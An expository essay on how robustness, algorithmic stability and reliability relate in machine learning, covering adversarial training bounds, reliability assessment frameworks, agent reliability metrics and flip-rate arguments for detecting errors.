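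Xu and colleagues use this construction to prove that Lasso's β is at least as large as the worst error it could make on a case labelled 0 after training on any dataset with half as many features. A fixed rule for breaking ties, such as always preferring column 1, doesn't solve the problem, because the extra example could have its 0 and 1 swapped. A squared penalty removes the tie, because splitting the weight equally gives a penalty of 0.45² + 0.45² = 0.405, compared with 0.81 for putting it all on one column. With that penalty, β falls in proportion to 1/n.

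According to Xu and colleagues, no algorithm that favours sparse models in the way Lasso does can have a useful uniform-stability bound. Such algorithms can still have a small generalisation gap, because uniform stability covers the worst possible training set, and datasets with an exact duplicate column and one contradictory example are unusual. Algorithmic robustness is useful here because it doesn't require the algorithm to choose the same weights each time. Bellet gives a similar reason for using it in similarity learning, where earlier proof methods could not handle penalties that produce sparse models.

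### When seeking robustness costs stability

Adversarial training is the usual way to make a neural network harder to attack. If r is the largest permitted change to an input, it replaces the ordinary loss with

adversarial loss on z = the largest loss on any z′ within distance r of z

A network can do well on this loss for its training examples but much worse for new ones. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. After roughly 100 passes through the data, accuracy under attack kept rising on the training images but began to fall on the test images. They saw the same pattern, which researchers call *robust overfitting*, when they continued training an existing ImageNet model.

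Xiao and colleagues explain it with the stability argument for stochastic gradient descent, which requires that shared examples not push the two training runs farther apart. The adversarial loss breaks this part of the argument. Even if the two runs have almost the same parameters, the worst attack on a shared image may differ between them. The two attacked images can be up to 2r apart, so the runs may take noticeably different steps from the same original image.

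Let G limit the steepness of the loss, as before, and let L_z limit how fast the direction and size of a training step change as the input moves. For a loss that is convex in the parameters, Xiao and colleagues prove that the average gap is at most

(2G²/n + 2G · L_z · r) · (α_1 + α_2 + … + α_T)

where α_t is the size of step t. With r = 0 this is the earlier bound for ordinary training. The term containing r does not shrink as the training set grows, because the runs can separate at every step instead of only at the one example that differs.

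For n = 10,000, G = L_z = 1 and r = 8/255, the new term is over 300 times as large as the old one. With a step size of 0.01, one pass through the data gives a bound of about 6.3, which is useless for a loss between 0 and 1. The formula therefore suggests a possible mechanism but doesn't give a usable guarantee. Xiao and colleagues also construct convex losses with the same imperfect smoothness for which two runs diverge at least in proportion to r√T, whereas their upper bound grows with rT. So some extra divergence is unavoidable under their assumptions, but this doesn't prove that it causes overfitting in real networks, whose losses are not convex.

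Their experiments fit the explanation. With a fixed step size, test accuracy under attack fell faster when the training attacks were larger. The theory also explains why some common remedies help. Stopping early limits the number of steps, and averaging the parameters from the whole run halves the bound on the gap without worsening the bound on training error. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) treats the lack of smoothness as the problem and looks for training algorithms that are uniformly stable despite it.

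An earlier analysis, *Robustness, Privacy, and Generalization of Adversarial Training* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2020), reached a less pessimistic conclusion about large datasets. Its bounds on the gap shrink as the training set grows, unlike the term that Xiao and colleagues found. He and colleagues argue that training on worst cases makes a model depend more heavily on a small part of its training set, and their bounds get worse as the ratio of the largest gradient in adversarial training to the largest in ordinary training rises. They derive the bounds through *differential privacy*, which limits how much one example can change the probabilities of different training outcomes, and they model the random variation in the gradients with a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve. This kind of randomness can hide the influence of a single example, so the disagreement depends partly on how much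 each proof relies on noise in training.

Wang, Liu and Gao (2024), in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, replace the worst possible dataset with an average over the actual data distribution. Their bounds also depend on where training starts and how much the gradients vary between examples. For convex losses, this approach refines only the part of the bound that shrinks with n, and the term in which r multiplies the number of steps remains. In their experiments on four image collections, the gap in performance under attack grew as r rose from 0 to 8/255 and was already large at 2/255.

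Wang and colleagues also tested networks on poisoned data, in which an attacker had slightly altered the images to undermine adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, stronger poisoning narrowed the gap between training and test performance under attack but also lowered test accuracy.

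## Reliability as a more general notion than robustness and stability

Robustness and algorithmic stability do not imply each other, but both might be aspects of a broader notion, and reliability is the usual candidate. Someone who calls a model reliable probably expects it to cope with a typing error and to give much the same answers after a routine retraining. Whether reliability covers both robustness and stability depends on what "more general" means, and people who make the claim mean different things by it.

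### Who makes the claim

Most versions of the view that reliability is the more general notion compare it only with robustness, not with stability. According to *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024), the 2022 draft international standard on the quality of AI systems, ISO/IEC DIS 25059, lists robustness as one part of reliability, along with maturity, availability, fault tolerance and recoverability. Two other ISO/IEC documents, from 2020 and 2021, instead treat reliability as a part of robustness. The survey calls the first arrangement reasonable but says the relationship is "still not fully understood".

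*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for people who assess AI products, also puts robustness under reliability. Its "reliability dimension" covers wrong predictions on regular inputs and on corrupted or manipulated ones, inputs the system was never meant to handle, and performance that declines over time.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) give the most exact version of this idea in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. They say their measure of reliability unifies a model's performance on new data with its robustness, as long as robustness is measured against the correct answer.

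Other writers treat reliability and robustness as separate but related notions. *MLHOps* (2023), a guide to running machine learning in healthcare, calls satisfactory performance "reliability" under unaltered conditions, "robustness" when conditions change, and "resilience" during a major disruption such as an attack. *Survey of Trustworthy AI* (2023) makes nearly the same distinction, linking reliability to known, standard conditions and robustness to a broad range of conditions that includes unexpected ones. On these definitions, neither notion contains the other, and a hospital could have a reliable model that is not robust.

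These sources hardly mention algorithmic stability. Microsoft's research project page, *Reliable Machine Learning*, names stability, fairness and explanation as the project's goals. It uses "stability" to mean that a model's properties carry over to other data distributions, which is different from algorithmic stability, and describes robustness to small perturbations as a special case. None of the sources claims that reliability generalises both robustness and algorithmic stability.

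### Does reliability imply the other two?

A more general term covers more cases, as "rectangle" covers squares and other shapes too. If every reliable model were robust and came from a stable algorithm, reliability would be the narrowest of the three notions, so it would not be more general in the literal sense. People who call it more general may still have this implication in mind, because they expect a reliable model to be robust and stable.

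Reliability does not imply robustness, even for a perfect model, since a threshold at 5 has to change its answer between 4.9 and 5.1. The implication also fails if we count only perturbations that leave the correct answer unchanged. The model with its threshold at 6 is always right for the user who never enters a number below 6, but lowering an input of 6 to 5.9 makes the model wrong, because the correct answer is still 1. This error doesn't affect the model's reliability for this user, who never enters 5.9.

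Reliability slightly below 100% guarantees even less. Suppose the numbers from 0 to 10 are divided into intervals of length 0.1, and a model is right everywhere except on a sliver 0.001 wide in the middle of each interval. The model is 99% reliable for a user whose numbers are spread evenly over this range. But every number lies within 0.05 of a sliver, so a change of at most 0.05 can always produce a wrong answer, and the model's robust accuracy at radius 0.05 is zero.

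The implication does hold in one case, when a model is right on every possible input and not just on those that people use. Such a model gives the same answer to any two inputs that share a correct answer, so no answer-preserving perturbation can change its answer.

Algorithmic stability is difficult to treat as a kind of reliability because reliability usually describes a model, while stability describes the algorithm that produced it. Suppose the correct model is a threshold at 5, and an algorithm returns this model if its training set contains an odd number of examples labelled 1, and "always 0" if the number is even. A user with an odd number gets a perfect model. Removing one example labelled 1 and retraining would give a model that is wrong for half of all inputs, but nobody could discover this by testing the perfect model.

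There is a weaker connection if the assurance covers every model that the algorithm might return. Two models can disagree about an input only if at least one of them is wrong, so

share of inputs on which f_1 and f_2 disagree ≤ R(f_1) + R(f_2)

The thresholds at 4.75 and 6 reach this limit, because their expected errors are 2.5% and 10% and they disagree on 12.5% of inputs. If an algorithm's models are each wrong at most 1% of the time, deleting a training example can change at most 2% of the answers. The limit is loose at ordinary error rates. The networks that Prastalo and Jablonka trained on the BACE molecules were right about 78% of the time, so any two of them could have disagreed on up to about 44% of the molecules, but Prastalo and Jablonka measured 16.1%.

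Žliobaitė goes further and treats agreement between models as independent of accuracy on new data, calibration and robustness, which all evaluate the predictions of a single model. This agreement, called "measurement stability", is broader than algorithmic stability and covers models that come from retraining, from a different model type or from deployment in another setting. The sum-of-errors limit prevents complete independence for classifiers, but it still allows enough disagreement for Žliobaitė's point to matter in practice.

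Philosophers also distinguish reliability from robustness. Vandenburgh's *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) starts from reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. If a classifier is 90% accurate in the situations where people use it, someone who believes its outputs will be right 90% of the time. Vandenburgh argues that this may justify the belief but is not enough for knowledge. According to the summary in Grote, Genin and Sullivan's *Reliability in Machine Learning*, the model must also pick up the right features and predict accurately in counterfactual situations. This extra condition would be unnecessary if reliability already implied robustness.

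### Robustness as reliability in one region of inputs

Dong and colleagues' claim is easier to defend because it makes robustness a case of reliability instead of a consequence of it. This works because they compare each prediction with the correct label instead of with the prediction at the centre of the region. They describe robustness in this sense, called *astuteness*, as the model's reliability conditional on the input falling in that region.

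Their method extends one that Xingyu Zhao and co-authors published in 2021. An assessor divides the possible inputs into regions that do not overlap and estimates two numbers for each. The weight w_i is the share of real inputs that fall in region i, which comes from the operational profile. The failure rate λ_i is the probability that the model misclassifies a random input from region i, which comes from robustness tests there. The probability of misclassifying a random input is then

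λ = w_1·λ_1 + w_2·λ_2 + … + w_K·λ_K

This is the probability of failure on demand, where each classification is one demand. The astuteness of region i is 1 − λ_i, so the model's reliability on a single demand is the weighted average of its astuteness across all regions.

Suppose that an assessor has three regions.

| Region | Share of use | Failure rate | Contribution to λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common inputs | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
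| Less common inputs | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| Rare inputs | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.0100 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0132 |

The model fails on 1.32% of demands, and about three-quarters of the failures come from the region that supplies 5% of the inputs. Removing every failure from the most common region would lower the total only to 1.25%, whereas halving the failure rate in the rare region would lower it to 0.82%. If a user's shares of the common and rare regions were swapped, the same model would fail on about 14.3% of demands. Only the weights depend on the user, so an assessor can measure the model's failure rates once and combine them with each user's weights.

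Such a total can be less certain than it looks. If the failure rate of 0.2 comes from 4 failures in 20 tests, its 95% confidence interval is about 6% to 44%. Even if the other two rates were known exactly, the total could be from about 0.6% to 2.5%. The assessor should therefore run most further tests in the rare region. For this reason, Dong and colleagues' method can produce confidence bounds as well as a single estimate.

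#### What the special case leaves out

Ordinary robustness is not a special case of reliability, because its definition does not refer to the correct answer, whichever region is chosen.

The usual worst-case definitions need some adjustment too. A verifier that checks whether a region contains any failure would give the same result for all three regions in the table, although their failure rates differ by a factor of up to 200. Dong and colleagues prefer to measure the proportion of failures, since some risk is acceptable in every practical application and a model will almost never withstand all possible changes to all inputs. That proportion doesn't help an engineer who is worried about attackers, but she can still express robust accuracy as reliability by including the attacker in the conditions of use. For example, if an attacker can shift every number by up to 0.5 before the threshold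 model receives it, and always picks the most harmful shift, the model is 85% reliable, which is its robust accuracy at that radius.

There are also two practical difficulties. First, each region has to be small enough for all its inputs to have the same correct answer. Dong and colleagues choose the size using *r-separation*, the property that inputs from different classes are always at least a certain distance apart. That may be reasonable for pictures of cats and lorries, but the running example has no such gap. Any region that extends to both sides of 5 contains inputs with different correct answers. Second, the failure rate depends on how real inputs are spread *within* a region. With a single region from 4 to 7, evenly spread tests would give the threshold at 6 a failure rate of one-third, but a user whose numbers in that region all lie between 6 and 7 would never see a failure. Smaller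 regions reduce both problems, but when each input consists of thousands of values, there are far too many regions to test them all.

Grote and colleagues describe a philosophical counterpart. Buijsman (2023) argues that a belief can count as the product of a reliable process if the process is reliable in a *local* range of circumstances, those similar to the actual one. The range has to be wide enough that the process didn't get the right answer by accident. This is close to astuteness, and it leaves open the same question of how large the neighbourhood should be.

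#### Adding the training procedure

Similarly, the assessor can bring in algorithmic stability by asking about the training procedure instead of one finished model. In the running example, training on all four examples gives a threshold of 6, and deleting one of them gives 6, 4.75 or 6.75. These thresholds have error rates of 10%, 2.5% and 17.5% respectively.

Suppose a user requires a model to be right at least 85% of the time. The threshold at 6 meets the requirement, but a user who retrains after losing 7.5 from the training set gets a model that does not. Three of the four possible deletions give an acceptable model, so the procedure is 75% reliable in this sense. The average error over the four deletions is 10%, the same as that of the original model, and would give no hint of the problem. (Four deletions from one tiny training set are a poor sample of the data that someone else might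 collect, so a real assessment would train on fresh sets.)

Astuteness also has a counterpart here, which is the share of inputs for which the answer is right whichever example someone deletes. All the thresholds give the right answer below 4.75 and from 6.75 upwards, which covers 80% of the inputs. The original model is right on 90%, so on 10% of the inputs it is right but deleting one particular example would make the answer wrong.

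Neither figure measures algorithmic stability. An algorithm might return a threshold of 4 or 6, depending on whether the number of examples labelled 1 is odd or even. Both models are 90% accurate, so the algorithm always meets the user's requirement, but deleting one example can change 20% of the answers. An algorithm that always returns a threshold of 7 is perfectly stable but never meets the requirement. Stability depends on how closely the models agree with each other, whereas reliability depends on how often each is correct. A notion of reliability based on correctness can therefore cover the versions of robustness and stability whose definitions include the correct answer, but not the standard versions, which leave it out.

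### Reliability as a set of measurements

Many researchers instead use "reliability" as a heading for several properties that they measure separately. Robustness is then part of reliability because they define reliability to include it. A definition can't be false in the way that an implication can, but some lists of properties may be more useful than others.

Grote and colleagues' list is the broadest, covering accuracy on data like the training data, robustness to other data, the way people use a model's output, and the opacity of its reasoning. It also comes closest to including algorithmic stability. In explaining why a model may do worse on new data than in training, they describe how much the best-fitting function changes when the data change slightly. For example, moving one data point hardly changes a fitted straight line but can greatly change a fitted polynomial of degree five.

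Their survey also describes *computational reliabilism*, the view that people may trust a model if it has a history of correct outputs. On this view, robustness is evidence for reliability rather than a component of it, and robustness tests are one of several safeguards, along with formal verification, past use and expert judgement.

#### Five scores for image classifiers

Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, turned the idea into a number. They gave each model a score from 0 to 1 for five properties and averaged them:

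- accuracy on new data from the training distribution
- accuracy on data from a different distribution
- accuracy under adversarial attack
- calibration
- the ability to flag inputs outside the system's domain

They evaluated more than 500 models on three image tasks: recognising animal species, classifying cancer in medical images and identifying land use from satellite pictures. The five scores were largely independent of one another, with a few exceptions that seemed specific to one dataset. More training data, combining several models and starting from a large pre-trained model all raised the overall score.

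Most changes to training improved only one score at a time. Adding edited copies of the training images, for example, helped with slightly different data but did not clearly improve calibration. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that funded the project, warns that a property nobody has measured, such as performance in a real hospital, might therefore stay the same even when every measured score improves. It advises regulators against using a single test for reliability and suggests choosing the properties that matter for each use.

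The five scores mostly don't rise and fall together, which also makes their average hard to interpret. If they did, one could argue that they measured a common underlying quantity. Instead, the average depends on which properties the researchers chose to include. A model that scores 1 on four properties and 0 under attack gets 0.8 overall, the same as one that scores 0.8 on everything. Even robustness alone may be too broad for a single score. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* describes 2019 work by Hendrycks and Dietterich, who found that image networks that resist adversarial examples do not necessarily resist natural changes.

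These were image classifiers from 2023 or earlier, and their scores are now mainly of historical interest. Researchers have since applied the approach to language-model agents.

#### Twelve scores for agents

Rabanser and colleagues looked at how engineers assess reliability in aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and process control, and found four recurring dimensions. They defined twelve metrics for these dimensions, each ranging from 0 to 1.

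| Dimension | Metric | How they calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs of a task that succeed |
| | Actions taken | 1 − average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the action frequencies of two runs |
| | Order of actions | 1 − average edit distance between two runs' action sequences, divided by the longer length |
| | Resources | exp(−v), where v is the average ratio of standard deviation to mean for time, cost and so on |
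| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with tool failures ÷ normal accuracy, up to 1 |
| | Environment | Accuracy with, for example, reordered data fields ÷ normal accuracy, up to 1 |
| | Prompt | Accuracy on paraphrased instructions ÷ normal accuracy, up to 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between confidence and success rate, over groups of tasks with similar confidence |
| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
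| | Brier | 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 or 0 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm | 1 − average severity of the violations, with 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high |

Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far two sets of frequencies differ. The consistency score averages outcome, actions and resources, with the two action metrics counting as one. The robustness score averages its three metrics, and the predictability score is the Brier metric alone. Overall reliability is the average of these three scores:

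reliability = (consistency + robustness + predictability) / 3

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the average and treat it as a separate hard constraint, because averaging would barely lower the score of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the remaining 1%. They do not test adversarial attacks.

They ran 15 models on two benchmarks. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose considerably while overall reliability barely improved. The leading developers' models had similar scores, which suggests that no company has solved the problem. Consistency and predictability appeared to need the most research.

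Some of the formulas complicate the comparison with accuracy. If an agent's success rate on every task rises from 10% to 50%, its outcome consistency falls from 0.64 to 0, and it recovers only as the success rate rises past 50%. Part of the weak trend could come from agents that now sometimes succeed at tasks they used to fail every time. The outcome metric also depends on the number of runs. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0, but with five runs per task its expected score is 0.2 because of chance. The prompt metric compares only totals. An agent that solves tasks 1 to 50 in their original wording and tasks 51 to 100 when they are reworded scores a perfect 1, even though rewording reverses the outcome of every task.

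#### Consistency without a correct answer

Language models have become much steadier on short, simple questions. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. They repeated each choice 50 times and estimated the sure amount at which a model was indifferent. They then reversed the order of the options, changed the response format, presented the sure amounts together or separately, and tried 68 variants of the text.

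Both kinds of variation mostly shrank from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, and larger models varied less than smaller ones. Among current models, repeating the prompt gave a standard deviation of at most 0.034 tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 0.312 for Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 also shifted by 1.459 tokens depending on whether it saw the sure amounts together or separately, while the other three did not shift at all. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but by its own definition a lower figure means more stability.)

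These improvements are compatible with the weak trend among agents, because an agent makes many choices in a row and small variations accumulate. If an agent makes its usual choice 99% of the time at each of 50 steps, independently, it follows its usual route in only about 61% of runs, which is below two-thirds consistency.

How much risk to take has no correct answer, so these results don't measure reliability in the sense of correctness. Mikaelson and colleagues measure reliability in the psychologists' sense, which also covers agreement between different versions of a test. They think newer models answer more consistently because these models more often choose the option with the higher expected value. Applying a simple rule every time produces very consistent answers, whether or not the rule is good.

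More formal measures have the same gap. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) scores a model by how far small changes to the input can shift its output probabilities. A score near 1 means that the largest shift for each input is small on average over the data, which also limits how many inputs can be very sensitive. If the average largest shift is 0.01, for instance, at most 5% of inputs can have a shift above 0.2, because more would raise the average above 0.01. But a model that gives every question the same wrong answer still gets the maximum score.

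### Whether accuracy belongs in the score

Rabanser and colleagues deliberately measure consistency separately from accuracy. An agent that fails every task every time scores 1 for outcome consistency, while one that succeeds at each task 90% of the time scores 0.64.

The overall score can produce the same ordering. Suppose that agent A always solves the same 1% of tasks, always fails the rest, and correctly predicts which tasks it will solve. Agent B solves each task with 90% probability and always reports 90% confidence. For simplicity, assume that both agents use the same actions and resources in every run and that neither loses accuracy when conditions change.

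| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 1 | 0.88 |
| Robustness | 1 | 1 |
| Predictability | 1 | 0.91 |
| Overall reliability score | 1 | 0.93 |
| Probability of success on a random task | 1% | 90% |

Agent A's single success matters for the calculation. With no successes at all, the robustness ratios would require dividing zero by zero.

Rabanser and colleagues leave accuracy out of their reliability metrics because it hides a difference that operators care about. Two agents may both succeed on 90% of runs. If one always fails on the same tenth of the tasks, its operator can learn which they are and give them to a person. If the other fails at random, its operator has to check everything. They argue that a less capable system can be highly reliable within its limits and that a more capable one is not automatically reliable, so evaluators should measure capability and reliability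 separately. They intend their metrics to complement accuracy.

*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) makes the same distinction. It compares repeated runs of the same model on the same task by how closely each run follows the sequence of tool calls that successful runs usually share. A model that always fails a task tends to follow a wrong sequence consistently, which the paper attributes to a lack of capability. The sequence varies most when a model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. The paper attributes these mixed results to unreliability, and predicts that monitoring an agent and correcting it when it drifts would help most in such cases.

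Definitions based on correctness do not allow this separation. *StaDRe and StaDRo* (2022) takes its definition of reliability from earlier work on dependable systems, "continuity of correct service", so an agent that always fails is not reliable. NIST's requirement that a system perform as required, without failure, also excludes such an agent. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* agrees with Rabanser and colleagues that average accuracy is not enough, but its measure is the probability that a system will perform correctly, and without unacceptable side effects, over repeated demands. This is stricter than accuracy in that a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning counts as a failure, but more lenient in that an agent succeeds if it recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and refers the matter to a person.

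The correctness-based usage is better because it matches the definition of reliability in engineering standards and avoids calling agent A perfectly reliable. But it also needs a measure of how consistently an agent solves the same task, which Rabanser and colleagues provide. Consider one agent that always solves 40 tasks out of 100 and always fails the others, and another that solves each task 40% of the time. Both have a 40% chance of success on a random task. An operator can make the first agent fully reliable by changing its operational profile to include only the 40 tasks it solves. Selecting tasks would not help the second agent, or an agent that always fails. To select from new tasks, the operator also has to know in advance which ones the agent can solve, and the discrimination metric measures how well the agent's own confidence indicates this.

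## Why a reliable model should not change its answer when the input changes slightly

A model can be perfectly reliable for one user and still be sensitive to small changes, like the threshold at 6 for someone who never enters a lower number. Yet engineers who certify safety-critical systems usually want insensitivity as well. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by specialists from the aircraft, railway and car industries, ask for "coherency", meaning that a model gives equivalent responses to similar inputs. One can defend this requirement with a short argument:

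1. A reliable model gives the correct answer throughout its conditions of use.
2. Those conditions include slightly varied versions of an input, such as a noisier sensor reading or a reworded question.
3. The variation leaves the correct answer unchanged.
4. The model therefore gives the same answer to both versions.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but only for changes to the input that leave the correct answer the same. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call these "nuisance" perturbations, and call changes that alter the correct answer "semantic" perturbations. The size of the change does not matter. Completely rewording a question should not change the model's answer if the meaning stays the same, but inserting the word "not" usually should.

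### What a changed answer reveals

If a model gives different answers to two inputs that have the same correct answer, at least one of its answers is wrong. A tester can therefore detect an error without knowing the correct answer.

Suppose a tester pairs each original input with one varied version. Let e be the model's error rate on the originals, e′ its error rate on the varied versions, and the *flip rate* the share of pairs that get two different answers. Every flipped pair contains at least one error, so

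flip rate ≤ e + e′

and therefore

mean error rate = (e + e′)/2 ≥ flip rate / 2

If 12% of the answers flip, the model is wrong on at least 6% of the inputs, counting originals and variations together. The same arithmetic gave the earlier limit on how often two accurate models can disagree on the same input.

The errors counted by the bound could be on the originals, the variations or both. With 12 flips in 100 pairs, the model could be right on every original and wrong on 12 variations, or the reverse. If a labelled test of the originals shows an error rate of 3%, the error rate on the variations must be at least 9%.

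Testing a model on more versions of each input gives more information about its errors. If a model answers ten wordings of a question and its answers split seven to three, at least three are wrong, whichever answer is correct. This is true whether the wording or random sampling caused the split.

Some variations may accidentally change the correct answer, in which case the model may be right to change its answer too. If this happens in up to 2% of the pairs, a flip rate of 12% guarantees only that the mean error rate is at least (12% − 2%)/2, or 5%. Also, e′ applies only to the variations that the tester chose. A tester who searches for the most harmful variation of each input will get a high flip rate, which may be a poor guide to errors in ordinary use.

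Flip rates are attractive when correct answers are hard to obtain. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* describes an insurer that uses a model to decide who is eligible for a policy. If a rejected applicant complains, the insurer would like to show that slightly different details would have led to the same decision. It might also check every decision in advance and pass the less robust ones to a person. But a robust rejection could still be a mistake, because the check only shows that the decision was not a close call for the model.

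### What an unchanged answer leaves open

The threshold model makes mistakes of this kind. Its threshold is at 6 and the correct one is at 5. If we call a prediction insensitive when no input change of up to 0.5 can flip it, the inputs from 0 to 10 fall into four groups.

| | Insensitive | Sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85% (0 to 5 and 6.5 to 10) | 5% (6 to 6.5) |
| Wrong | 5% (5 to 5.5) | 5% (5.5 to 6) |

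If we treat every sensitive prediction as an error and every insensitive one as correct, we will wrongly flag 5% of the inputs and miss half of the model's errors.

A worse model can have a larger share of missed errors. If the threshold were at 8, the model would be wrong on 30% of inputs, but only those between 7.5 and 8 would also be sensitive. The other 25% of inputs would be wrong and insensitive, because inputs are sensitive only near the model's own boundary, while errors occur everywhere between that boundary and the correct one.

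The flip-rate bound is correspondingly loose. As before, when the model's threshold is at 6, random changes of up to 0.5 flip 2.5% of its predictions. All these flips happen between 5.5 and 6.5, where the correct answer is always 1, so the bound applies. It guarantees a mean error rate of at least 1.25%, but the actual rate is 10%.

A model that always answers 0 never changes its answer when the input changes slightly, but it is wrong for half of all inputs. Requiring accuracy as well doesn't necessarily exclude such models. In *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, Vandenburgh considers a disease that 2% of patients have. A model that never reports the disease is right 98% of the time and passes every test for changed answers, although its answers don't depend on the patient's health.

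### Small changes that should change the answer

The premise that a small change in the input leaves the correct answer the same is false near a true boundary. With changes of up to 0.5, this affects the 10% of inputs between 4.5 and 5.5, where even the perfect threshold at 5 has to change its answer. No useful model can avoid this, because twenty steps of 0.5 lead from 0 to 10, and a model that never changed its answer at any step would give 0 and 10 the same answer.

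The argument can be defended as applying only to changes that preserve the correct answer, but the tester must then know which changes those are. Delseny and colleagues point out that calling a change "small" requires a measure of similarity, that good measures are very hard to design for inputs with many dimensions, and that any measure is the analyst's choice.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) explain in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* why it is hard to define a slight change. Suppose a measure of distance always placed inputs with the same correct answer closer together than inputs with different ones. Anyone who had it could label every new input correctly by taking one labelled example of each class and copying the label of the nearest. Finding such a measure is therefore as hard as solving the original task. Testers instead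 use particular changes that they know to be harmless, such as an extra space in a sentence, but then they learn only how the model handles those changes.

#### Models that are too insensitive

Jacobsen and colleagues found that image classifiers ignore many changes that matter. They built a network that can run backwards. It turns a picture into a list of numbers, uses some of them as class scores and ignores the rest. They combined the class scores from one picture with the ignored numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second picture, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. An attack on an ordinary network had a similar result, though the scores matched only approximately. Jacobsen and colleagues partly blame the standard training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence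 to predict the label but not for using all the relevant evidence.

Those changes were large, but Tramèr and colleagues looked for the same fault within the distances that researchers use to measure robustness. They tried to turn handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset into different digits, changing each pixel by at most 0.4 on a scale from black (0) to white (1). They then asked 40 people to label the results, and counted an attempt as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw an image agreed on a new label. An automated method succeeded for 37% of its images, and editing by hand succeeded for 88%.

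They then tested a model with a certified robust accuracy of 87% at this distance. On 100 automatically altered digits, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time. On 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as good as guessing among ten digits. The certificate was mathematically correct, but it was based on the original image's label, which was no longer right for many of the altered images.

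Less robust models did better on this test. An undefended network agreed with the new labels on 51% of the automatically altered images that people had relabelled, compared with 8% for a network designed to resist attacks. Agreement with people fell when Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against increasingly large perturbations. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, had already reported that networks trained to resist small changes were more vulnerable in this way than undefended ones. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data reduced the problem, but networks trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended network.

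This evidence comes from images of simple digits and a very generous limit on the size of the change. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset for which anyone could train strongly robust models. For photographs, they cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people labelling CIFAR-10 pictures, and work in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a printed shower curtain. The usual benchmark limits of 8/255 and 4/255 are well below these values, so the results are mainly a warning against demanding robustness to ever larger changes.

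Flip tests can't detect a model that changes its answer too rarely, but a tester can reverse them by using pairs whose correct answers *differ*, such as "the payment is now due" and "the payment is not due". If a model gives both the same answer, at least one is wrong, so the mean error rate on these pairs is at least half the share of pairs that get the same answer. A model that always answers 0 passes every flip test but fails on every one of these pairs, so its error rate on them is at least 50%. The threshold at 6 fails on the pair 4.8 and 5.2 because it gives both the same answer.

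### Inputs that hardly ever occur

The argument also assumes that the changes to the input occur under the conditions of use. Sensor noise and rewording do, but the worst possible change to an image may never occur unless someone searches for it. If no one does, that change has almost no weight in the operational profile, and a model that fails on it can still be highly reliable.

How common attacks have to be before robustness pays depends on what it costs in ordinary accuracy. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 in several ways. An ordinary network classified 93.81% of unaltered pictures correctly and none under attack. A network trained with TRADES, a method that penalises changes in the output near each training image, classified 84.46% of unaltered pictures correctly and 48.58% under attack. If a is the share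 of inputs that an attacker has altered, the two networks are equally accurate when

93.81 · (1 − a) = 84.46 · (1 − a) + 48.58 · a

This gives a ≈ 0.16, so the robust network makes fewer errors only if attackers have altered more than about 16% of the pictures. A stronger attack would raise this figure, because the robust network would then get fewer of the altered pictures right.

The calculation gives all errors equal weight. A bank might accept many extra mistakes on ordinary payments to prevent one large fraud, so it could prefer the robust network even if attacks were much rarer than the calculation requires. Vandenburgh recommends robustness to attack only where attacks are sufficiently likely, and notes that people can be fooled too, for example by a mule disguised as a zebra. The bank could also keep attackers away from the model's inputs. Restricting access works for a hospital's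 scanner, but not for a program that looks for fake accounts on social media, because the people who run those accounts supply the inputs.

### When the answer is a number

If a model predicts a quantity, a small change to the input should often change the answer slightly. For example, a car braking at a steady 8 metres per second squared stops in about 48.2 metres from 100 km/h and 49.2 metres from 101 km/h. A model that gave the same distance for both speeds would be wrong for at least one of them. Delseny and colleagues allow for such cases by requiring responses to be "similar or identical".

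The test for errors needs only a small adjustment. Let D be the difference between the model's two answers and B the largest possible difference between the correct ones. To get from one of the model's answers to the other, one can go through the two correct values, and this route is at least as long as the direct one:

D ≤ (error on x) + B + (error on x′)

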